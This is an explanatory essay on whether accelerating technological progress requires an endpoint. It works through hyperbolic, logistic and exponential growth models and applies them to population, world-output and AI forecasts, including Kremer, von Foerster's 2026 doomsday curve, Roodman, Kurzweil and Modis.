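# Whether accelerating technological progress requires a defined endpoint

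## Growth curves and four meanings of "endpoint"

Technological progress accelerates when better tools help people make still better tools, so that each gain tends to arrive sooner than the one before it. Economists, physicists and AI researchers have written equations for this process, and in some of them the growing quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. People can easily mistake that date for a final state that progress moves towards, which raises the question of whether accelerating progress needs a defined endpoint of this kind or only needs each gain to help produce the next.

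The answer depends on what "endpoint" means, and related terms do little to clarify it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is a rate of progress that goes to infinity in finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible. Another is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, after which progress slows. Sandberg complains that the word has led people to assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

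### Four things an endpoint can be

An endpoint can be a *ceiling*, the highest value the growing quantity can reach. If a lake can feed 1,000 fish, 1,000 is the ceiling on its fish population. We can know the ceiling without knowing when the population will get near it.

An endpoint can also be a *divergence date*, the date at which a growth formula becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It has a date but no final level, because the formula passes every finite level before then.

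A *target* is a state that someone names in advance to measure how much progress remains. Examples are a vaccine against a particular disease and a computer that beats the world chess champion. Progress can continue after reaching a target.

Finally, an endpoint can be a *purpose*, the thing a process is for. Aristotle distinguishes this from a last stage in *Physics*. A poet had written that someone who died "has the end for the sake of which he was born". Aristotle calls the line absurd because death is the last stage of a life but not its purpose. He argues that not every last stage is an end, "but only that which is best".

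Three of these meanings appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development. It uses the word "endpoint" for a ceiling, the limits of intelligence, where AI levels off in the model's last stage. It also tracks targets, such as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Finally, it predicts that one measured trend in AI ability will eventually "shoot to infinity", which is a divergence if it happens on a definite date. An objection to one of these three does not affect the other two.

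### Three growth equations

Let x be the growing quantity, t the time in years, and dx/dt the rate at which x changes. Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = kx

where k is a constant. The yearly increase is always the same percentage of x, so every doubling takes the same time. At k = 0.01, or 1% a year, that is about 69 years. The quantity grows without limit, but on any given date it is finite.

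Logistic growth adds a brake:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at the rate r. When x reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of r. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, so x approaches this ceiling but never reaches it. In Sandberg's example, x is knowledge and K is everything that anyone could find out about a universe of finite complexity.

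Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of kx, so each time x doubles, the growth rate doubles and the next doubling takes half as long as the last. Growth is superexponential whenever its percentage rate rises, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind.

Of the three equations, only the logistic has a parameter for a final value, K, which anyone using it must supply or estimate. The exponential and hyperbolic equations need only a starting value and k.

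### Where a divergence date comes from

The hyperbolic equation nevertheless produces a date. To see how, move everything containing x to one side:

dx/x² = k dt

Then add up both sides from the start, where x has the value x₀, to time t:

1/x₀ − 1/x = kt

Solving for x gives

x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

The bottom of this fraction starts at 1 and falls steadily. It hits zero at t = 1/(kx₀), and there x becomes infinite.

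If x₀ = 1 and k = 0.01 a year, the quantity reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75 and 8 at year 87.5, so the first three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into exactly 100 years, and the formula diverges at year 100. That date isn't specified separately but follows from x₀ and k. A starting value of 2 would move it to year 50, and halving k alone would move it to year 200. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) uses the mathematical terms "spontaneous" or "movable" singularity, because the date depends on where the process starts.

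The same solution can still be written in terms of the divergence date, t*, as x = 1/(k(t* − t)). This form is convenient for fitting data, and Johansen and Sornette use a version of it for world population and output, with t* as an unknown to estimate. Here t* replaces the starting value, so the formula has no more parameters than before. A law can also contain a date from the outset, such as dx/dt = x/(100 − t). Starting from x = 1, this law gives exactly the same curve as the worked example, so one has to look at the equation to tell whether the date was put into the model or derived from it.

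Squaring x is not essential. Consider

dx/dt = kx^(1+e)

where e is any number above zero. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* gives the divergence date for this family, which in the present notation is t* = 1/(e·k·x₀^e). With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.01, an e of 1 gives year 100 again, an e of 0.1 gives year 1,000, and an e of 0.01 gives year 10,000. The date recedes as e shrinks, but it disappears only at e = 0, where growth is exponential.

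That result holds for powers of x, and other laws behave differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a test that covers any law of the form dx/dt = f(x), provided f stays positive. The time needed to climb one small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that height. Add up these times all the way to infinity:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to ∞

If the sum is finite, the quantity diverges on that date; otherwise, there is no such date. The sum is infinite for the law dx/dt = x log(x). When x starts above 1, its percentage growth rate rises forever, so growth is superexponential, yet x is finite on every date.

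A rising growth rate thus does not prove that a quantity will diverge. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the quantity soon becomes enormous but never diverges.

Modellers who use diverging formulas rarely take the infinity literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and says that modellers typically expect the formula to fail before t*. Johansen and Sornette read a divergence as the sign of an approaching "change of regime", by analogy with phase transitions in physics. Some economists have ruled out such equations altogether, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict a standard for a simplified model, which may describe growth well for a limited period and then stop applying.

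### A distant ceiling leaves almost no trace in early data

One thing that could make a diverging formula fail is a ceiling. The hyperbolic equation takes the same brake as the logistic:

dx/dt = kx²(1 − x/K)

There is now no divergence date, since x can never exceed K. Solving the equation as before gives the time at which x reaches any level below the ceiling:

t = (1/k) × [1/x₀ − 1/x + (1/K) ln(x/x₀) + (1/K) ln((K − x₀)/(K − x))]

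The first two terms in the square bracket are the earlier hyperbolic answer. The other two are the delay the ceiling causes, and both are multiplied by 1/K, so a high ceiling causes very little delay. The table keeps x₀ = 1 and k = 0.01 and varies only the ceiling.

| Ceiling (K) | Year when x reaches 2 | Year when x reaches 10 | Year when x reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
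| 10,000 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.1 | 90.2 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 50.7 | 92.4 | Never |

With a ceiling of 1,000, tenfold growth takes about 90.2 years instead of 90. To detect the ceiling, someone measuring x over those nine decades would have to notice a delay of less than three months. Even then the delay would prove little, because a value of k a quarter of one percent lower produces the same delay with no ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 makes x reach 10 about eleven weeks sooner.

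Without a ceiling, x is infinite at year 100. With a ceiling of 1,000, x is about 184 at year 100 and still accelerating. It passes 500 half a year later and is within 1% of the ceiling shortly after year 101, so nearly all the evidence about the ceiling appears in the last two years of a century.

Forecasters who fit S-shaped curves know this problem well. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early observations carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about how growth slows. If the process is exactly logistic and the measurements are perfect, three observations are enough to determine the whole curve, including its ceiling. Neither condition can be relied on in practice. Small errors in early measurements produce huge errors in the estimated ceiling, and there is seldom a good reason to believe that the slowdown is exactly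 logistic. The paper gives an alternative curve in which nothing slows growth until the quantity reaches half of its ceiling. Below that point growth is purely exponential whatever the ceiling is, so even an infinite number of perfect observations from that stage would not reveal the ceiling.

Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 article that used a fitted curve to forecast about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, with a peak that October. By September 2021 the actual count was at least ten times as high. They also simulated an epidemic and refitted the curve as new cases came in. Until the real turning point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry (2021)* reports an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings for a logistic curve, even when it is fitted to data from both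 its early and middle stretches.

The same limitation applies to divergence. Ord points out that his test adds up times over all values of x from the present one to infinity, whereas data cover only the values x has already reached. Growth may speed up or slow down at later values. Unless one assumes a particular form for the growth law, no finite set of observations can confirm or rule out divergence, though a growth rate that rises with x is some evidence of divergence.

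### Takeoff, effective compute and time horizon

Three terms from AI forecasting will recur. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or, more loosely, the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, dates it from a threshold often described as human-level to superintelligence. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson uses an earlier starting point. He measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

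Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines *effective compute* as the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, a training run using it counts as three times as large. This is a simplification because it treats the gain as equal at every scale. In experiments Epoch AI cites, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older type of network grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as training computation rose 30-fold.

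A *time horizon* measures the length of task that an AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs for the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

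The fitted curve is a logistic that plots success rate against task length. Its limits of 0% and 100% apply to the success rate, so they imply no ceiling on how long horizons can become. METR fits an exponential to the growth of horizons over time. It has seen no slowdown that would justify a logistic, and it warns that fitting a logistic to only the early part of the curve can yield "wildly different asymptotes" from small differences in the data.

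## The view that acceleration needs only feedback

On one view, an accelerating curve describes a process at work today and does not indicate where that process will end. Larger populations produce more ideas, better ideas support larger populations, and the growth rate rises with each pass through this loop. The hyperbolic equation fits this view because it needs only a starting value and a constant. Supporters still have to show that such a loop existed and explain the divergence dates people have calculated from the equation. One of those dates, 13 November 2026, has just passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

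### How population growth could speed itself up

The economic theory behind the loop comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It starts with a world of farmers on a fixed amount of land. Let P be population, A the level of technology and a a number between 0 and 1. Output is

Y = A × P^a

Because a is below 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before, and income per person falls as population grows. Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that when income per person is above a certain level, population grows until income falls back to that level, so technology determines the size of the population. If land's contribution to output, 1 − a, is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

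The other half of the loop concerns ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. A million farmers can use a new plough design as easily as one can, so every invention benefits everybody. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of possible inventors:

(dA/dt)/A = gP

where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology, which gives

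(dP/dt)/P = [g/(1 − a)] × P

Multiplying both sides by P produces the hyperbolic equation, dP/dt = kP², with k = g/(1 − a). The right-hand side depends only on present conditions, namely how many people there are, how inventive they are and how much land matters to production. Kremer also considers the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so population still diverges at a finite date.

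To test the equation, Kremer compared world population with its subsequent growth in 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Population growth averaged under 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

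The obvious objection is that the early population figures are guesses, since nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BC. Most of them come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who had only archaeological and anthropological evidence for dates before 200 BC. Kremer replies that random errors would tend to hide the link between larger populations and faster growth. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Three other sets of estimates also show growth rising with population.

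But those estimates differ widely for particular periods. McEvedy and Jones estimate that population rose from 170 million in the year 1 to 265 million in 1000. John Durand estimates that it rose from 300 million to 310 million, about one-thirteenth the growth rate. The standard sources also aren't independent of each other. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all dates before 1500.

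The broad acceleration holds despite these doubts. Some scholars estimate the population in 10,000 BC at ten million instead of four million, which would lower average growth over the next ten thousand years from 0.037% to 0.028% a year. Both rates are far below the 2% that the world reached in the 1960s. The exact shape of the curve is much less certain, and a divergence date depends on it.

### The same loop in isolated regions

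A single curve for the whole world cannot show that population drove technology. Technology might have accelerated for some other reason and made population grow with it. Kremer therefore looked for places where the two explanations lead to different results.

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and largely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster, since they presumably started with more people. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years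 earlier. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this match would be 1 in 120.

Kremer also tried to reproduce population densities in 1500. He assumed that every region had the same starting density and land quality, and chose the value of k that gives the correct density for the Old World. The last column below comes from solving the same equation for the divergence date.

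| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500, estimated | People per km² in 1500, calculated | Divergence date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by choice of k) | about AD 1570 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 | about AD 15,300 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | about AD 116,000 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | about AD 14 million |

This calculation fails badly as a forecast. It has the Old World's population becoming infinite around 1570, requires a k about six times as large as the one in the world data, and puts density in the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate. But the last column illustrates that a divergence date has little to do with an endpoint. The same mechanism with the same k gives dates millions of years apart, depending only on how many people each region began with.

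### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that the human growth rate could rise with population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate, and so can form larger and larger coalitions until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may cope better with hazards, allowing the population to grow faster.

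They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the curve that fitted best. With t as the year, it was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of this curve, which is almost exactly a hyperbola because its exponent is so close to 1. The divergence date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November and that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday.

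The table compares the formula's mid-year values with actual population figures, which come from Kremer for years before 1990, DeLong (1998) for 1990, Yakovenko for 2023 and the United Nations (2024) for 2024.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1998 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |
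| 2024 | 76.2 | 8.2 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's bibliography of the debate includes a 1987 item from *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population then fell behind the formula, around 1993 according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and the gap soon became absurdly large. At the start of 2026 the formula gave about 205 billion people. Moving the divergence date 5.5 years later, to allow for the margin of error, still gives 23 billion people for 2024.

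### Why population left the curve

Population growth departed from the hyperbolic law well before total population fell below the forecast. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak in the population growth rate to 1968, at 2.1% a year. Under hyperbolic growth, that rate would have kept rising. By the 1980s the formula required growth of about 2.4% a year, but population was growing by 1.8%. The total stayed above the curve for another decade because it had already been well above it.

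The cause was falling fertility. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in 2015–20 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* puts the average at 2.2, just above the 2.1 that generally keeps a population steady. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that it probably fell below the replacement level in 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a birth rate of about half its 1960 level, and it is now slightly below that.

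Kremer explains the slowdown without adding a ceiling. The simple version of the loop assumes that population responds instantly to better technology, but real populations can grow only so fast. Once technology improves quickly enough, income per person therefore starts to rise. Extra income raises the number of surviving children when people are poor but tends to lower it when they are rich, partly because parents' time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. The loop speeds up until it makes people rich enough to have smaller families. This explanation appeared 25 years after population growth peaked, so it did not predict the slowdown, but it does show that the process that causes acceleration can also end it.

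Yakovenko re-examined the population record from 10,000 BC to 2023 by plotting one divided by population. On this plot, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches zero on the date the hyperbola diverges. From about 1800 to 2000, the data follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they curve above it. The data before 1700 fit a slower curve that diverges in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, which supported more people, who in turn extracted more fuel.

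That result undermines the 1960 claim by von Foerster and colleagues that Charlemagne could have calculated the date of doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. On Yakovenko's curve, someone with good data in Elizabeth's reign would have missed by more than a thousand years, because the date moved when the strength of the feedback changed.

Yakovenko goes on to replace the infinity with a peak. Near the present, the proposed formula is approximately

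N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The formula is almost the same as a hyperbola long before 2030. It peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls back to 5.8 billion by 2062. The data support the bend after 2000, but they do not establish when the peak comes, because the formula is symmetrical around the old divergence date and would put a peak there whatever caused the slowdown. Dates of 2040 and 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well, but Yakovenko rejects them because with those dates the formula does not fit later data.

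Demographers who project births and deaths expect a much later peak. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability of a peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. Yakovenko allows that the decline could come a decade or two later than 2030.

### World output and random histories

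Population no longer follows the curve, but the loop might now run through output. Richer societies spend more on research, and better technology raises output even if nobody has more children. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tested the idea on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people times a subsistence income of $400, to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 prices.

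A smooth equation leaves out events such as the Black Death. Such events matter a great deal when growth builds on itself, since a society that invents the wheel a thousand years late gets everything that depends on wheels late as well. Roodman therefore added a random shock at every moment. In rough form, with y as output,

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here, s is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay from outside the loop. B determines how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output raises the feedback term by about 46%.

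Adding randomness to the model still left an infinite economy almost inevitable, though Roodman had hoped it would make that outcome only possible. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the form of the model is correct, the probability that it never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

The simulations also show that the same mechanism can produce very different dates. Roodman ran the fitted model twenty times from the actual level of output in 10,000 BC, with only the shocks differing between runs. Output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one run and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others.

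Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This fit is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because the simulated histories take off at dates that differ by thousands of years. Roodman ran a stricter test by fitting the model only to data before a given date and then forecasting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four observations since 1990 were all low in the forecast range. The model underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth, which matters most for a forecast of 2047.

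The output series adds less independent evidence than its length suggests. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so output estimates largely repeat population estimates. Hanson (2000) describes an even tighter connection in an earlier series by DeLong, who found that income per person rose with population growth between roughly 1850 and 1950 and used that relation to estimate missing incomes for earlier periods. An error in the ancient population figures would carry over into output.

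Roodman treats the infinite output as a symptom of instability and does not expect it to occur. In a simple example of how the instability arises, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment then doubles all four inputs. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used with technology that is twice as good, yield four times the output. That allows four times as much reinvestment, so each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36.

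Textbook growth models avoid this outcome because economists usually assume that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. When Roodman let output affect technology and every other input, steady growth became almost impossible, and the economy tended to explode or decay. Inventions take time to spread, and that delay is enough to turn an infinite result into a very large finite one. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion became a boom followed by a collapse. Roodman concludes that growth may depart sharply from its recent steady path, upwards or downwards, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

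### A series of exponential phases

The poor fit around the industrial revolution is consistent with a different interpretation of the same history. Hanson models world output over two million years as a sum of exponential terms, each with its own constant growth rate. Together, these terms reproduce the surges that followed toolmaking, farming and industry.

The growth rate of a sum of this kind rises even though each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose one sector of an economy starts at 1,000 and grows by 1% a year, while another starts at 1 and grows by 5%. At first the total grows by barely more than 1% a year. After about 178 years the sectors are the same size and total growth is 3%, and it then climbs towards 5%. The growth rate rises for centuries, but there is no date at which output becomes infinite, and the acceleration fades once the faster sector dominates.

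If Hanson is right, past acceleration required only the most ordinary kind of feedback, growth in proportion to size. His model does not explain why each phase has the growth rate it does. As Roodman describes the model, the dynamics behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors and took different lengths of time to become visible. Hanson also extrapolates from past phases to a future one in which output doubles in days. Roodman observes that an endless series of ever faster phases would still lead to a singularity.

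The data do not settle whether history accelerated smoothly or in steps. Kremer found no statistical break in 1800 using data up to 1980, but did find one using data up to 1960. Yakovenko's switch around 1700 supports the stepwise view. A model with a few exponential terms and one with a single power law can both fit about two dozen uncertain data points, but only the power law reaches infinity at a specific date.

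*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus, instead looks for signs of an approaching growth explosion in modern data. Its central question is how easily computers and software can substitute for other inputs, including labour. If they can do so easily enough, growth should eventually accelerate. Along the way, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The data predate today's AI systems, and an accelerating process can look ordinary until late, so the tests are evidence against an explosion already under way, but much weaker evidence against a later one. They also show that economists can look for this kind of feedback without specifying a final level of output.

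### What a missed date refutes

A hyperbolic forecast makes a claim about a mechanism and assumes that the mechanism's strength will stay the same until the divergence date. If the date passes without a divergence, the claim, the assumption or both must be wrong, but the missed date alone doesn't show which.

Ancient population estimates, though rough, yield a similar failed prediction. In Kremer's table, population doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, growing by about 0.07% a year. If growth is hyperbolic, the time left before population becomes infinite is one divided by the current growth rate. In 3000 BC, this rule would have predicted infinite population in about 1,440 years, around 1560 BC. Growth instead stayed slightly below 0.07% for two thousand years. It then rose to 0.14% after 1000 BC and, after many interruptions, to 2% in the twentieth century. The failed prediction shows that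 k was not constant, but growth still tended to be faster when there were more people.

The same rule explains why so many fitted dates fall in this century. Any quantity that follows a hyperbola and is growing by 2% a year is 50 years from the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Anyone who fits a hyperbola during a period of fast growth will therefore get a date within a few decades, so the closeness of 2026, 2030 and 2047 is weak evidence that population and output share an endpoint.

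The current break is more serious than the ancient one because one link in the loop has reversed. Since 1968, population growth has slowed even as the population has risen, and in rich societies extra income no longer leads to larger families. The population loop therefore doesn't describe the present, though this doesn't refute the claims that more researchers produce more ideas and that better ideas raise output. Feedback could continue if the extra output pays for research instead of children, but growth since 1990 has been low compared with Roodman's model, so there is no sign that this substitute is as strong as the old loop.

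If supporters of the feedback view can replace one loop with another whenever a predicted date passes, no evidence could count against them. They need to say in advance which link matters and how strong it is, so that their claim can fail a test. Kremer did this for the isolated regions. Roodman did it by forecasting each observation from earlier ones, and his forecasts partly failed.

The missed date has much less bearing on whether history had a destination. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to population counts and put no target or purpose into the equation. They worked out what would happen if past growth continued, then recommended a way to stop that growth. Someone who believed that progress has a destination could consistently have rejected their forecast in 1960, and would have needed other evidence for the destination even if the curve had held.

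## The view that acceleration leads to a destination

People who think technology is heading somewhere in particular usually accept that feedback drives it, but they disagree about where it leads. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it to multiply human intelligence so much that human life is transformed. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis expects technology to level off at a ceiling, perhaps soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also describes a ceiling, but a much higher one set by the laws of physics. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution has a purpose.

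### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces better methods that the next stage uses, which leads to exponential growth. In the second, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the exponential rate itself rise. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

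Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about once a year by 2001. He also estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. On that basis he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate.

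The mathematics is simple. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use. With constant spending this gives dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially at a rate b, the equation becomes

dW/dt = c·e^(bt)·W

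and its solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(c/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

The percentage growth rate, c·e^(bt), rises forever, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that growth rates at the Singularity "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that progress will only look infinite to people with today's mental powers.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does not imply infinite progress by a definite date, though critics sometimes attack it as if it did. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's achievements amount to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The world would supposedly match them in 14 years, and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval and, after 15 steps, arrives at a century's progress every eight hours. But intervals that keep halving imply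 hyperbolic growth, and all of them would fit into 28 years. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, the successive intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth is about 11 months. If the exponential growth rate itself rose, the intervals would be shorter, but progress still would not become infinite on a definite date.

### How a threshold produces the year 2045

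Since the curve has no special date of its own, Kurzweil has to choose a height and read off the year in which the curve reaches it. The 2001 essay uses the human brain. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, which Kurzweil calls one human race, give 2 × 10^26. The curve that he fits to the historical data is

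calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Under the formula, $1,000 buys one human brain's worth of calculation around 2023 and one human race's worth around 2049. It buys a thousand human races' worth around 2056, a million around 2061 and a billion around 2067, with no unusual change in the curve in any of these years.

Kurzweil points out that even large errors in the brain estimate shift the dates by only a few years. If the brain is ten times as powerful as he thinks, the first date moves from about 2023 to 2026. For the same reason, the formula gives a date in this century for nearly any threshold someone might propose. By 2100 it reaches about 10^58 calculations per second, which is 10^42 times his estimate for a single brain.

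The 2045 date comes from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected machine computation to exceed the capacity of all human brains by the early 2030s, but he reserved the word "Singularity" for a profound and disruptive change in human capability, which he predicted for 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a forecast that by then "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI.

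Kurzweil's threshold of a billion is a judgement about how much change counts as the Singularity. On his dates, machine computation grows about a billionfold between the early 2030s and 2045. A threshold of a million would therefore bring the Singularity forward by roughly four years, and a threshold of a trillion would delay it by about as long. Kurzweil expects growth to continue past 2045 until it approaches the limits of what matter and energy can support, which he thinks will become an issue within a couple of centuries. His theory therefore also has a ceiling, but he doesn't use it to calculate the 2045 date.

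### Modis's case for an early ceiling

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long and that natural growth is logistic. On this view, an accelerating trend is the early part of an S-curve whose upper limit is not yet apparent.

Modis tries to estimate how far a trend is from its ceiling. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it started out as exceeds it by a proportion p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis takes as the point where people can no longer confuse the two. A trend that still looks exponential might therefore have just under eightfold growth left, and this is a minimum because a trend much nearer its beginning would also look exponential.

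Modis estimates the most that computing could still grow by assuming that a process below roughly 10% of its final size cannot have a serious impact on society. He places the apparent take-off of US oil production, transistors per microprocessor and world population at between 7% and 13% of their ceilings. If computing has reached the same point, it has at most 14-fold growth left, far short of a billionfold.

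This argument depends mostly on the assumption about social impact. Early growth data provide very little information about the ceiling, so Modis infers it from the effect a technology already has on society. But that effect depends on what people use the technology for, and a cheap and useful device could change daily life at a thousandth of its eventual performance.

Modis's own examples show how uncertain the ceilings are. A logistic curve fitted to world population over the last 2,000 years levels off at 1.75 trillion people around 2700. That is about 170 times the peak the United Nations now projects, and Modis puts the uncertainty at up to 75% either way. He also expected growth in transistors per processor to slow, with less than an eightfold increase still to come. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, a different kind of processor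 made from two joined pieces of silicon, was announced in 2024 with 208 billion.

### Whether a chain of S-curves has a ceiling

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that engineers switch to a new technology when the old one approaches its limits. A series of S-curves can therefore add up to continuing exponential growth. Computing had already gone through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to follow.

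Modis answers that the chain itself can follow a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In his model, the life cycles of successive products lengthen until the middle of the large curve and then shorten. Someone who saw a computer company's product names changing three times as often as before could conclude that the underlying technology was about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil treats shortening intervals between technologies as evidence of acceleration, so the same observation supports opposite forecasts. A person has to assume or reject a ceiling before choosing between them.

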